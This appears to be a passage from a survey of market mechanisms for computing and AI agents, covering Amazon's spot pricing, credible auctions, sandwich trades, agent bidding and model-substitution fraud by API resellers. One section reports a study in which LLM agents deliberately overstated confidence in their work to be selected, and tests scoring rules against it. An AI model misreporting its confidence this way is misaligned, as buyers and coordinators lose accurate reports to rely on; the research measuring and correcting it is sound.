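These rules do not conserve money. Each new agent starts with a fixed sum that doesn't come from a parent, and rent removes money from circulation. The payment rule also lets an agent bid more than it has. An agent with 2 credits can bid 50, win, pay the 50 and end up 48 in debt. If it earns no reward, the system deletes it along with its debt, and the previous winner keeps the 50.

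Prices also carry less information than in Baum's version. The system gives each new agent a bid slightly above its best competitor's, which guarantees it a trial, and then never changes that bid. An agent's bid therefore reflects the competition when it arrived, and only later bankruptcies correct bad bids.

On a set of mathematics problems, a group of agents limited to short answers improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but averaged 43.9% across runs. A single agent without those limits scored 51.9%. Raising the rent, or raising or lowering the rewards, reduced the group's average to between 39.0% and 41.8%, so performance depended on how rent and rewards were set.

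To test whether one versatile agent could take over, Qi and colleagues also added an agent with access to every tool to a group of specialist agents working on financial research. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy while the specialists kept multiplying. This is some evidence against monopoly, but the same researchers owned all the agents, so none had an owner trying to profit at the others' expense.

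### Real money in place of credits

Real money solves many of the problems with credits. A lab that runs out can ask its funder for more. The market doesn't depend on a fixed stock of credits that departing users can drain, and a new account brings no free money to inflate prices. The graduating student could spend the $800 on something more useful than a trivial experiment. Shneidman and colleagues add that real money would reward institutions for keeping their machines running even if they rarely used the network. A fee on each transaction could pay for upkeep, and newcomers could buy a little time without paying a fixed charge to join.

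Using real money instead of credits makes theft more profitable. Someone who broke into a Mirage account could only have run experiments on sensor nodes, and an administrator could have restored the balance. Stolen money can be spent anywhere, and thieves can also reach it through an AI agent that is authorized to make payments. Keeping a currency closed, so that it can't be exchanged for money, is only partial protection, because credits become worth stealing once people will pay for them. Shneidman and colleagues note that when the operators of online games tried to keep their currencies closed, players set up outside markets to trade them.

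Researchers also objected, because they didn't want to lose machines to colleagues with more money. Suppose a lab with $10,000 bids $30 to avoid an afternoon's wait, and a lab with $200 bids $20 for its most important experiment of the year. The richer lab wins, although its job matters less. If both had started with 100 credits, the poorer lab could have won by bidding half its budget.

Shneidman and colleagues reply that research grants already create this kind of inequality, which is true but is no reason for a shared system to add to it. Virtual currency does not guarantee equality either, since Mirage gave Intel's own projects twice as many credits and shares as everyone else. But an administrator chose that ratio and could have changed it, whereas the operator of a real-money market cannot control how much its users can spend.

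## Market operators who use their position against bidders

A commercial operator keeps the money it collects, whereas the people who ran Mirage had no use for the credits they took in. The commercial operator is also usually the only party that sees every bid. Amazon's market for spare capacity in its EC2 cloud rental service is the best-studied case of how much bidders can learn about the price in such a market.

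### What Amazon told bidders

Amazon opened the market on 14 December 2009. Customers bid a maximum hourly price for a virtual machine, and everyone whose bid exceeded the current "spot price" got a machine at that price. If the price later rose above a customer's bid, Amazon shut the machine down. In *Expanding the Cloud* (2009), on the blog All Things Distributed, Amazon's chief technology officer told customers that the company set the price "based on current supply and demand", and Amazon (2009) used similar words in its press release. Customers could look up past prices for each machine type and region, which the blog post recommended as a guide to bidding.

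The description suggests an auction in which the provider ranks the bids, serves as many as it has machines for, and charges all the winners the highest losing bid. The published price would then be a real customer's bid, and a rise would mean that more customers wanted machines or that fewer machines were free. Chelupati and Pary later described the old system the same way in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*, a post on Amazon's own blog, writing that the spot price had been the highest unfulfilled bid.

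### Reconstructing the price from its history

Amazon published only recent prices, but outsiders had been saving them. In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013) analysed 64 of the resulting price histories, one for each combination of eight machine types, four regions and two operating systems. Their main evidence covers 20 January to 13 July 2010. For each possible bid, they calculated the fraction of the time it would have kept a machine running, which is the fraction of the time the spot price was at or below the bid.

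Availability followed nearly the same pattern everywhere. It rose in a straight line as the bid went from a floor price to a ceiling price, then levelled off sharply, usually above 95%. If the floor were 40 cents and the ceiling 45 cents, a bid of 42.5 cents would keep a machine running about half the time, and a bid of 45 cents almost always. Amazon also rented out the same machines without interruptions at a fixed "on-demand" price. As a fraction of that price, the floor and ceiling were the same for every type of Linux machine in California, Ireland and Singapore. In Virginia, all types shared a different range.

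Real bids are unlikely to produce such a pattern, because customers on three continents would have had to arrive independently at the same range and the same straight line. Many would also have had to bid inside that range, even though a slightly higher bid would have protected them from nearly every interruption.

Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues concluded that the price was usually a hidden reserve price, which moved at random inside the range whatever customers bid. From eight Singapore histories they reconstructed a formula that would generate it:

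*Δᵢ* = −0.7 *Δᵢ₋₁* + *ε*

Here *Δᵢ* is the latest price change, *Δᵢ₋₁* is the one before, and *ε* is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.39 times the width of the range. Each change tends to undo 70% of the previous one, so a rise of 2 cents leads on average to a fall of 1.4 cents. If the formula gives a price outside the range, the software draws a new value of *ε*. The same values, 0.7 and 0.39, fitted seven of the eight machine types.

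Other checks supported the same conclusion. Use of three commercial clouds run by IBM followed a weekly cycle, but the spot prices did not. The average price was at or slightly below the middle of the range, whereas occasional high bids would have pulled it above the middle. The researchers also simulated auctions using records of real computing jobs. The straight line and the sharp bend appeared when the reserve price moved randomly, but not when it was constant.

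The spot price was inside the range 98% of the time, on average, across the 64 histories. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues think that bids set the price only during the other 2%. The 98% is a share of time, though an article in the trade magazine DCD gives it as a share of the histories.

This is strong evidence against the simple auction Amazon described, but it is an inference from prices alone. Nobody outside Amazon saw the bids or the code, and a different hidden rule could have produced the same pattern. The 2011 conference version stated that prices were usually not market-driven, while the 2013 version says only that the findings suggest this. The finding also applies only to a limited period, because prices in the market's first weeks, and again by October 2011, looked like those of an ordinary auction with a fixed minimum. Chelupati and Pary's account may therefore be right about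 later years, but it doesn't fit most of 2010. Amazon declined DCD's requests for comment.

The hidden rule also had a weakness that customers could have exploited. In the first half of 2010, the price never changed within an hour of the previous change, or between 90 and 120 minutes after it. If Amazon shut down a customer's machine because the price rose, the customer did not pay for the unfinished hour. The researchers estimated that a customer who bid exactly the current price 31 minutes after a change had about a one-in-four chance of getting some 45 minutes of free computing. Amazon later made the timing much harder to predict.

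### Why a lawful reserve price can mislead

Sellers are generally free to refuse bids below a secret reserve price, and such prices are common in auctions. Amazon had good reason to use one, because it let the company sell otherwise idle machines without undercutting its own on-demand service. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda told DCD that the problem was not the reserve price but Amazon's claim that supply and demand set its prices, because people planned their budgets and research around that claim.

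Suppose a provider has ten idle machines and receives three bids, of 60, 55 and 50 cents. It can fill all three, so the reserve price becomes the market price. If the provider raises the reserve from 40 to 44 cents, the published price rises by 10% although supply and demand haven't changed. A customer who mistakes this for growing demand may raise its bid or delay its work. Researchers made the same mistake when they used the price histories to estimate what customers were willing to pay. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues also speculate that constant price changes could hide weak demand from investors, but they offer no evidence that Amazon intended this.

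Very high prices are just as hard to interpret. In *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing*, George, Wolski and colleagues describe a large machine type in California whose price was below $1 on the morning of 26 January 2016, then jumped to about $2 and again to $22.08, where it stayed for roughly six hours. They suspect that Amazon set a hidden reserve price to stop such machines from running, but customers may have caused the high price instead. Steve Fox, who runs the Amazon reseller AutoScalr, told DCD that customers used to bid absurd sums to avoid interruption, expecting to pay them for only a few minutes, until Amazon capped prices at ten times the on-demand rate. If enough customers bid the cap, the price would stay there. The cap would have been $22.08 if the on-demand price was $2.208 in 2016. George and colleagues give an on-demand price of $1.19, but that was the price when they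 wrote.

### The end of bidding

On 28 November 2017, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* announced that Spot prices would adjust gradually to long-term trends in supply and demand. Customers could still set a maximum price, but outbidding others no longer protected a machine from interruption.

Researchers disagree about whether this made computing more expensive. George and colleagues found higher prices for many, but not all, machine types, and DCD puts the average increase in their results at 37% to 61%. Baughman, Caton and colleagues (2019) report in *Deconstructing the 2017 Changes to AWS Spot Market Pricing* that the average machine became 11.55% cheaper, but they write later in the paper that prices generally rose.

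Much of the disagreement probably arises because George and colleagues removed extreme prices before comparing. Suppose a machine used to cost 30 cents an hour for 23 hours of the day and $10 for the remaining hour, an average of about 70 cents. If it now costs 40 cents an hour all day, the average has fallen, but a customer who never bought at $10 pays a third more. The effect also depended on job length. In Baughman and colleagues' simulations, jobs of under an hour became more expensive and longer ones generally became cheaper.

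Customers also lost information. Under the old system, they could tell from a rising price that an interruption was likely. Rich Wolski, one of George's co-authors, had helped build a tool that told scientists how much to bid to keep a machine for a day with 99% probability. The tool stopped working because Amazon now uses an undisclosed rule to choose which machines to shut down. Wolski told DCD that the new system was no longer a market, only retail pricing that changes over time.

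### An invented second bid

A reserve price does more damage if the operator chooses it after reading the bids. In the overnight auction described earlier, the provider could invent a rival bid of $99, just below Arden's $100, and charge Arden $99. Arden learns only that it won and what it owes, and it would learn the same if a real rival had bid $99. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a deviation from the rules "safe" if everything each bidder observes has an innocent explanation of this kind. An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the operator more than following the rules.

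An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging an elderly customer who mailed in high bids the full amount of his bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. The trade publication Digiday reported in 2017 that some online advertising exchanges raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in. A broker who earns a 10% commission can also quote the buyer more than the seller asked and keep the difference.

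A sealed auction cannot be both strategyproof, meaning that honest bidding is each bidder's best strategy, and credible, meaning that the operator cannot profit from cheating that bidders would not detect. In a strategyproof auction, the price the winner pays must depend on the other bids. The operator reads all the bids before it announces the price, so it can charge the highest price the winner would believe. It cannot do this in a first-price auction, because a winner who bid $100 knows that it owes $100.

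An auction with a rising price avoids this problem because the operator doesn't know how high the last bidder would go. Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and Birch drops out at $80. The provider can sell to Arden for $80, or pretend that Birch is still bidding and raise the price to $81. But it knows only that Arden's value is between $80 and $100, so there is a one-in-twenty chance that Arden will drop out before $81. The slot would then go unsold, because Birch has already left. The expected revenue from the lie is $81 × 19/20 = $76.95, less than the $80 from selling honestly. Raising the price further lowers expected revenue even more, to $45 at a price of $90.

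Akbarpour and Li prove that a revenue-maximizing auction can have any two of the following properties but not all three: it is static (each bidder submits one sealed bid), strategy-proof (bidders do best by bidding their true value, whatever others bid), and credible (the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that no single bidder would detect).

| Auction | One sealed bid each | Honest bidding is best | Operator gains nothing by cheating |
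|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Rising price | no | yes | yes |

The proof covers the sale of one item to bidders whose values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution, in auctions where only the winner pays. Within those limits, the designer has to give up speed, simple bidding or protection from the operator. Speed matters in advertising, where some auctions must finish in milliseconds. Rising-price auctions have another advantage for AI agents, because the language models that Zhu and colleagues tested bid closer to their true values in them than in sealed-bid auctions.

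Later work narrows the choice of auction further. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers a seller who has private information and can manipulate the timing and reserve price during the sale. Of the standard formats that Akbarpour and Li found credible, only the rising-price auction remains both credible and revenue-maximising under these conditions. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) studies sellers who bid under false identities. Among revenue-maximising auctions, only the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts, meets the paper's stricter standard, because a false bidder can act only by accepting the price, which leaves the seller buying its own item.

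*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to services that share limited capacity, such as sensors, nearby servers and a cloud system that an AI agent on a phone might rent together. The paper calculated that, on a set of example networks, inventing bids raised the operator's revenue by about 0.9% to 2.2% of the total value the market created, and no service went to the wrong user. The gain is small but recurs with every sale, and bidders who suspect the cheating lose their reason to bid honestly. The paper proposes making the operator commit to the bids publicly, or separating the operator from the revenue. The second remedy fails if the operator keeps even a small ownership stake.

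### Deciding whose trade goes first

An operator can also profit by choosing the order in which it carries out trades. This is easiest to observe on blockchains, where pending transactions are often public, so a trader can see someone's order and trade ahead of it, which is called front-running. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) described bots on Ethereum that looked for profitable trades and outbid one another in fees to have their transactions placed first. The fees went to the miners, who chose the order. The paper used the term "miner extractable value" for what miners could gain from this power, and warned that large gains could tempt them to rewrite recent parts of the ledger.

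In a sandwich trade, the attacker buys just before a customer and sells just after. Suppose an automated exchange holds 100 coins and $10,000, and sets its price so that the number of coins times the number of dollars stays at 1,000,000. A customer wants to spend $1,000 on coins. The table ignores fees.

| Step | Coins held | Dollars held |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100.00 | 10,000 |
| Attacker spends $1,000 and gets 9.09 coins | 90.91 | 11,000 |
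| Customer spends $1,000 and gets 7.58 coins | 83.33 | 12,000 |
| Attacker sells 9.09 coins for $1,180 | 92.42 | 10,820 |

The attacker makes $180, and the customer gets 7.58 coins instead of 9.09. Customers can protect themselves by setting a minimum number of coins they will accept. If this customer's minimum is 8.5 coins, the attacker can spend only about $358 before the customer's trade and makes about $71. An AI agent trading for its owner has to set the minimum high enough to discourage the attack but low enough that ordinary price movements don't make the trade fail.

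Sandwich trades need a market that handles orders one after another. In an auction that clears all its bids together at one price, arriving first brings no advantage, although the operator may still be able to delay a bid until the next round. Despite its name, Mirage's auction sandwich was a different tactic, in which a user split one request so that a rival's larger bid no longer fitted.

### A technology released to change the rules

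Participants can also exploit whoever sets the rules. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes a "Poisoned Apple" effect, in which releasing a new AI model shifts money from one side to the other even though nobody uses the model.

In the model, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to bargain for them, and a regulator chooses the rules, such as whether the agents may send free-form messages and how many rounds they have. For each set of rules, the researchers calculate the equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by switching alone. The regulator then picks the rules whose equilibrium scores highest on fairness or on efficiency.

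In one example, four models are available and the regulator wants fairness. Under the fairest rules available, Alice earns 0.49, Bob earns 0.50, and fairness is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to the rules that are now fairest, with fairness of 0.990. Neither side uses the new model under these rules, but Alice's earnings rise to 0.52 and Bob's fall to 0.46.

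To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues used 587,000 decisions that 13 language models had made in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, collected earlier for a different purpose. They took every set of two to twelve models, added each missing model in turn, and recalculated the outcome. This gave 53,079 comparisons for each combination of game type and regulator's goal, of which there were two. Many additions helped one side and hurt the other, and in some settings roughly three in ten of those cases were Poisoned Apples. After 43% to 53% of all additions, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best.

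The researchers added models mechanically and did not model a company's decision to release one, so these figures show how often a release could have the effect, not how often a company would plan it. The 13 models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old. The regulator is assumed to know every equilibrium and to change the rules for even a tiny improvement, such as the 0.014 gain in fairness in the example. A regulator that changed rules less readily would be harder to manipulate this way, but it would have to accept the lower score when someone did use the new model.

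Letting the regulator ban one model made Poisoned Apples more common. Their share rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining with a fairness goal, and from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion with an efficiency goal. The regulator's best response to a release was sometimes to ban a different model and also change the rules, which gave each release more ways to alter the outcome. The share eventually fell as the regulator could ban more models, because fewer models remained that either side could threaten to use.

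## Sellers who overstate their ability or deliver less than was bought

In a market where AI agents sell their work on tasks, the buyer has to rely on what each agent claims it can do when choosing one. The buyer then has to trust that agent, and the companies that supply its models and machines, to provide what they charge for.

### An auction for work that may fail

In a reverse auction, sellers bid for a buyer's task. Price alone is a poor way to choose between agents that may fail, so each agent can also state its chance of success. Suppose a software fix is worth $100 to a buyer, who pays the winner's price whether or not the fix works. The buyer multiplies $100 by each agent's stated chance, subtracts that agent's price, and picks the agent with the highest result.

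| Agent | Price | Stated chance | True chance | Gain the buyer expects | True average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dale | $30 | 80% | 80% | $50 | $50 |
| Elm | $20 | 60% | 60% | $40 | $40 |
| Firth | $40 | 95% | 30% | $55 | −$10 |

Firth wins although it is the most expensive and the least capable, and the buyer loses $10 per task on average. Inviting more bidders can make this worse, because it becomes more likely that one of them greatly overstates its chance of success.

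Paying only for success limits the damage. The buyer would then gain an average of $18 from Firth, but would have gained $56 from Dale. Honest agents would also have to charge more to cover their failed attempts. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, give the price at which an agent breaks even:

*b* = (*c* + *L* × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

Here *c* is the cost of an attempt, *L* is the penalty for failure and *p* is the chance of success. If an attempt costs 10 cents and the penalty is $2, an agent with an 80% chance of success must be paid 62.5 cents to break even. If it believes its chance is 93%, it will bid 26 cents, so it can win jobs on which it loses money on average.

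### How well models predict their own success

Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether language models can supply the numbers for such a bid. They gave six models 93 bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. Before attempting any fix, each model estimated its chance of success and the number of tokens it would use.

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | Tokens estimated | Tokens used |
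|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

The models' success rates differed by about 5 percentage points, but their stated chances of success differed by more than 30, so a buyer who trusted the stated chances would mostly have been choosing based on the models' confidence. Only the two Claude models predicted their results better than a constant guess equal to the model's average success rate. Every model underestimated its token use, Gemini by a factor of 31.

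The researchers then used the break-even formula to turn these estimates into bids. Each model bid alone against a random reserve price between $0 and $1. Gemini won 84.6% of these auctions and earned 30 cents per task, the most of any model. GPT-5.2 was equally capable but won 5.4% and earned 0.6 cents per task. It would have earned 38.5 cents if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Underconfidence therefore lost the sellers more money than overconfidence, probably because all six could do most of the tasks.

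Overconfidence did more harm when the models competed directly. In a separate test with 50 tasks, the six models bid for each task and an operator assigned it to the bidder with the best score. The models fixed 29 bugs in the first run and 23 in the second. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, whose aggressive bids displaced better-suited models. When a single language model assigned the tasks instead, the models fixed 27. Since two runs of the same market differed by six bugs, the test cannot show whether bidding is better or worse than central assignment.

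The researchers also tried giving each model a summary of its record on the other tasks, including its success rate and how over- or underconfident it had been. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, but the average auction profit fell from 8.5 cents to 8.2, and the gap to perfect knowledge narrowed only from 24 cents to 23. The summary corrected each model's general level of confidence, but good auction results also depend on knowing which tasks a model will fail. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at predicting their own failures.

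### Exaggerating on purpose

When researchers asked the models in MarketBench to estimate their chances of success, the models gained nothing by overstating them, so their mistakes were presumably honest. Feedback about past results can help correct such mistakes, but an agent that knows its chance is 60% and says 93% to win the job needs an incentive to tell the truth.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how payoffs affect the confidence that agents report in their own work. Six agents each prepared a contribution to a web search and stated their confidence in it, and a coordinator would use the two contributions with the highest stated confidence. The agents then restated their confidence under different payoffs, with their contributions unchanged. When selection was rewarded, stated confidence was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0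 to 1, than in a neutral repeat of the question. Of the agents that could get themselves selected by exaggerating, 95.8% did so.

The usual remedy is a scoring rule that pays most, on average, for an honest probability. One such rule pays 1 − (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the contribution is right and 0 if not. An agent that overstates its belief by *d* loses only *d*² on average. If it must add 0.05 to be selected, it loses 0.0025, which is less than almost any reward for selection. Adding this rule cut the exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% of those agents still got selected by lying.

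Audited pivot scoring changes the payment to

*T* = −*G* − *D* + (*z*/*ε*) × (*x* × *y* + *η* × *S*)

The first term takes back *G*, the benefit of being selected. The second charges the agent for *D*, the loss to the agents it displaces, which is the VCG payment described earlier. The platform checks each contribution with probability *ε*, and *z* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A checked agent receives *x*, the value of its place, if its contribution was right, plus the accuracy score *S* weighted by *η*. Dividing by *ε* makes up for the contributions the platform doesn't check.

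Suppose one place is available and is worth 1 if the selected contribution is right, and selection brings a benefit of 0.5. An agent believes its chance of being right is 0.6, and its rival has reported 0.7. The table shows the agent's average payoff when the platform checks everything and *η* is 1.

| Agent's report | Scoring rule alone | Audited pivot scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest, not selected) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
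| 0.8 (selected) | 0.72 + 0.50 = 1.22 | 0.72 + 0.60 − 0.70 = 0.62 |

Zhou and colleagues prove that an honest report is then the agent's single best choice, provided the agent cares about its average payoff in the current round and the platform knows exactly how much the agent gains from being selected. The second condition is hard to meet in a real market, because an agent's owner may value a job for the customer it brings. In one simulation where the platform misjudged this gain by 5%, its selection matched the one honest reports would have produced only 46.5% of the time. The proof also doesn't cover collusion.

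When agents had a tool that calculated the payoff of each possible report, the average gap between what they reported and what they believed was 0.325 under the scoring rule alone and 0.014 under audited pivot scoring. A simpler rule that only took back the benefit of being selected and scored accuracy reduced the gap to 0.007. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing the reward for selection. The charge for displacing others helped mainly when agents miscalculated their payoffs. In simulations with such errors, it reduced wrong selections from 18.6% to 11.2%.

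Checking fewer contributions saves work but makes payments more erratic. When the platform checked one in ten contributions, it checked none of the six agents in about half the rounds, and the variance of the payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking. A small seller could run out of money before its payments averaged out.

### Making the seller carry the risk

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to routing, the choice of a model for each query. Each seller states its cost *c* and the probability *p* that the buyer's evaluator will accept its answer. The seller's score is *V* × *p* − *c*, where *V* is the value of a good answer, and the highest positive score wins. If the evaluator accepts the answer, the winner receives *V* minus the runner-up's score. If not, the winner pays the runner-up's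 score.

The paper's simulation has five sellers competing for a query worth $20, taking its units as dollars. These are the top three.

| Seller | Cost | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $13.80 | 95% | 5.25 |
| 3 | $12.80 | 88% | 4.81 |
| 2 | $12.00 | 73% | 2.62 |

Seller 4 wins. It receives $15.19 if it succeeds and pays $4.81 if it fails, for an average profit of 44 cents. The buyer ends up $4.81 ahead either way. If seller 2 claimed to be certain of success, it would win with a score of 8 but lose an average of $2.63 per query. The rule is strategyproof if sellers report what they believe about the evaluator and learn nothing about their own answers from rivals' bids.

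If seller 2 sincerely but wrongly believes it cannot fail, it wins and bears the loss itself. This protects the buyer only if a failed seller pays, so Chen and colleagues suggest that sellers fund a reserve in advance. The buyer also needs a reliable evaluator. If the evaluator accepts a wrong answer from seller 4, the buyer pays $15.19 for nothing. Fault-tolerant mechanism design (2008) assumed that everyone could see whether a task had succeeded. Chen and colleagues allow for errors by both sellers and the evaluator, and prove that the resulting loss grows at most in proportion to the combined size of those errors.

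The auction gave better quality for the money than five centralized routers on recorded answers from 11 models to six sets of test questions. Its lead over the best router ranged from 3 percentage points on a programming test to almost nothing on a common-sense test. The researchers trained the sellers' predictors themselves and had them bid honestly, so these results measure routing and don't show whether real sellers would lie.

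### Selling more computation than the answer needs

A provider can also profit after the sale without lying. Many models improve their answers by doing extra work on each request, such as writing a longer chain of reasoning, and the customer pays for this test-time compute. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user and providers charge 25% more than their costs. The first provider can run its model in two modes.

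| Mode | Accuracy | Provider's cost | Price | Provider's profit | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $0.06 | $1.09 |
| High | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $0.55 |

The only rival offers the user a gain of at most $0.38, so the first provider keeps the customer in either mode. It chooses the high mode, which quadruples its profit and halves the user's gain. The user gets a better answer and is billed correctly, but the extra accuracy is worth $0.40 and costs $0.75 to produce.

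The harm from this behaviour depends heavily on which models compete. In a simulated market of nine small Llama and Qwen models answering school mathematics questions, the behaviour destroyed 16% of the total benefit that users and providers could have shared. With three reasoning models, the loss was 0.6%.

The paper proposes a second-price auction in which providers bid a price and a quality, and a platform verifies the quality. The winner does best by running the mode with the greatest total benefit, which in the example is the low mode. The user would then pay 90 cents and gain 50 cents, slightly less than before. The auction prevents the waste, but when the runner-up is weak, the winner keeps most of the savings. In the simulations, however, users' gain rose by 29% with the nine models and by 2.8% with the three.

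### Bills the buyer cannot check

A provider that charges by the token can defraud customers, because the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charges twice as much for the same word. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) studied whether requiring the provider to reveal how likely the model was to choose each token would prevent this. The provider could then report only sequences the model could plausibly have produced. In tests with a small Llama model, a dishonest provider could still overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model was free to pick unlikely tokens, and by 0.28% when its choice was narrower.

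The same paper proves that, if a bill is the sum of a price for each token, the provider has a reason to misreport unless the price depends on the characters in the text. Charging per character removes this incentive, but the provider's profit then varies with how many characters each token covers.

Charging per character doesn't protect buyers from being overcharged for text they never see. OpenAI bills invisible reasoning tokens as output, according to company documentation cited in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). Models often produce ten or more times as many reasoning tokens as answer tokens, according to *CoIn* (2025), so most of a bill may be for hidden text. Agent services can also hide operations, and *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns of "call inflation", in which the provider overstates how many it carried out.

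An outside auditor can check a provider's reported token count for visible text. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test in which the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for each text and subtracts this from the reported number. A running score starts at 1, and each new output multiplies it by 1 + *λ* × *E*, where *E* is the excess in reported tokens and *λ* is a chosen weight. The auditor accuses the provider when the score passes 20, which happens to an honest provider at most one time in twenty. With a steady excess of one token and a weight of 0.05, the score passes 20 after 62 outputs. In the experiments, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 outputs, but the auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which companies with proprietary models may refuse to share.

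### A cheaper model under the same name

The evidence for overbilling comes from simulated providers, but there is evidence of model substitution in services that people pay for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers of models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. The resellers' services appear in 187 research papers, and individuals who do not disclose their identity run 15 of the 17.

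The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, answers from what two resellers sold as GPT-5 matched those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. In a controlled trial, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so chance errors are unlikely to explain most of the 11 mismatches.

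Cost-cutting doesn't explain all of the mismatches either. In four cases, the match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which suggests careless routing or an error in the tool. The largest drop in quality involved Gemini-2.5-flash, which answered 83.8% of questions on a medical exam correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The tool identified it as Gemini-2.5-flash every time, so a buyer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

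A buyer who asks only a few ordinary questions may not notice that a seller has substituted a different model. Qwen2.5-7B, which one reseller apparently supplied as GPT-4o-mini, scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, while the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a much cheaper test. The auditor repeatedly asks the model to pick a number, letter or colour, then compares its choices with those from the official service. This works because models differ in which options they pick most often. Once the auditor has a stored record of the official model's choices, a check takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Across 240 pairings of 16 models, the test detected complete substitution at a high rate.

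A reseller that substitutes only some of the time is harder to catch. If it substitutes on one request in ten, the difference in the pattern shrinks to a tenth, so a test needs roughly a hundred times as many requests to detect it. At the same price per request, that would cost between $0.30 and $4.80, which is still cheap for a large customer. But the reseller may recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore aims to test ordinary traffic while wrongly flagging any honest service at most 10% of the time.

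Tests for substituted models can wrongly flag honest providers, who also change their settings. Miao and colleagues found that even small changes could make the real model fail such a test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged substitutes 78% of the time and honest services with a slightly altered setting 8% of the time. If 50 of 1,000 services used substitutes and the other 950 were honest but had altered that setting, the test would flag 39 substitutes and 76 honest services, so about two-thirds of the flagged services would be honest.

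### Machines that do not exist and scores nobody worked out

Decentralized compute markets pay many separate owners to supply machines, so they have to check that the machines exist. In 2024, io.net, a network that rents out other people's GPUs, had to deal with false GPU registrations. An operator can test a registration by sending a job that only the advertised chip could finish in time. Passing the test shows that the owner had such a chip at that moment, but the owner could use one chip to pass the test for ten registrations unless the operator tests all ten at once.

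Checking also costs money, so the checkers have a reason to skip it. On Bittensor, a network that rewards participants for AI work, some of the validators who score the work copied other validators' scores instead of judging it themselves. If nine of ten validators copy the tenth, the network pays ten validators for one independent judgment. A network can make copying harder by having validators submit sealed scores and opening them all at once. But when the quality of the work changes slowly, a validator can still copy the previous round's scores and be nearly right.

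### What deposits and trusted hardware add

A spot check deters cheating only if the seller has something to lose. Suppose a provider saves $2 per job by using a cheaper model, and the buyer tests one job in 50. If the test always catches a substitute, the provider must stand to lose at least $100, for example as a deposit. If the test catches only 78% of substitutes, the deposit must be about $128. If it also wrongly flags 8% of honest jobs, an honest provider would lose an average of 20 cents per job and would have to add that to its price. A large deposit also keeps out small sellers. Most of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified could simply disappear, and four of the 17 had already closed.

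Rerunning a job on independent machines provides stronger evidence. Repeating one job in 50 adds about 2% to computing costs. But a language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a single mismatch proves little unless the checker can reproduce the original random choices. The checker also needs a copy of the model, which the owner of a proprietary model is unlikely to share.

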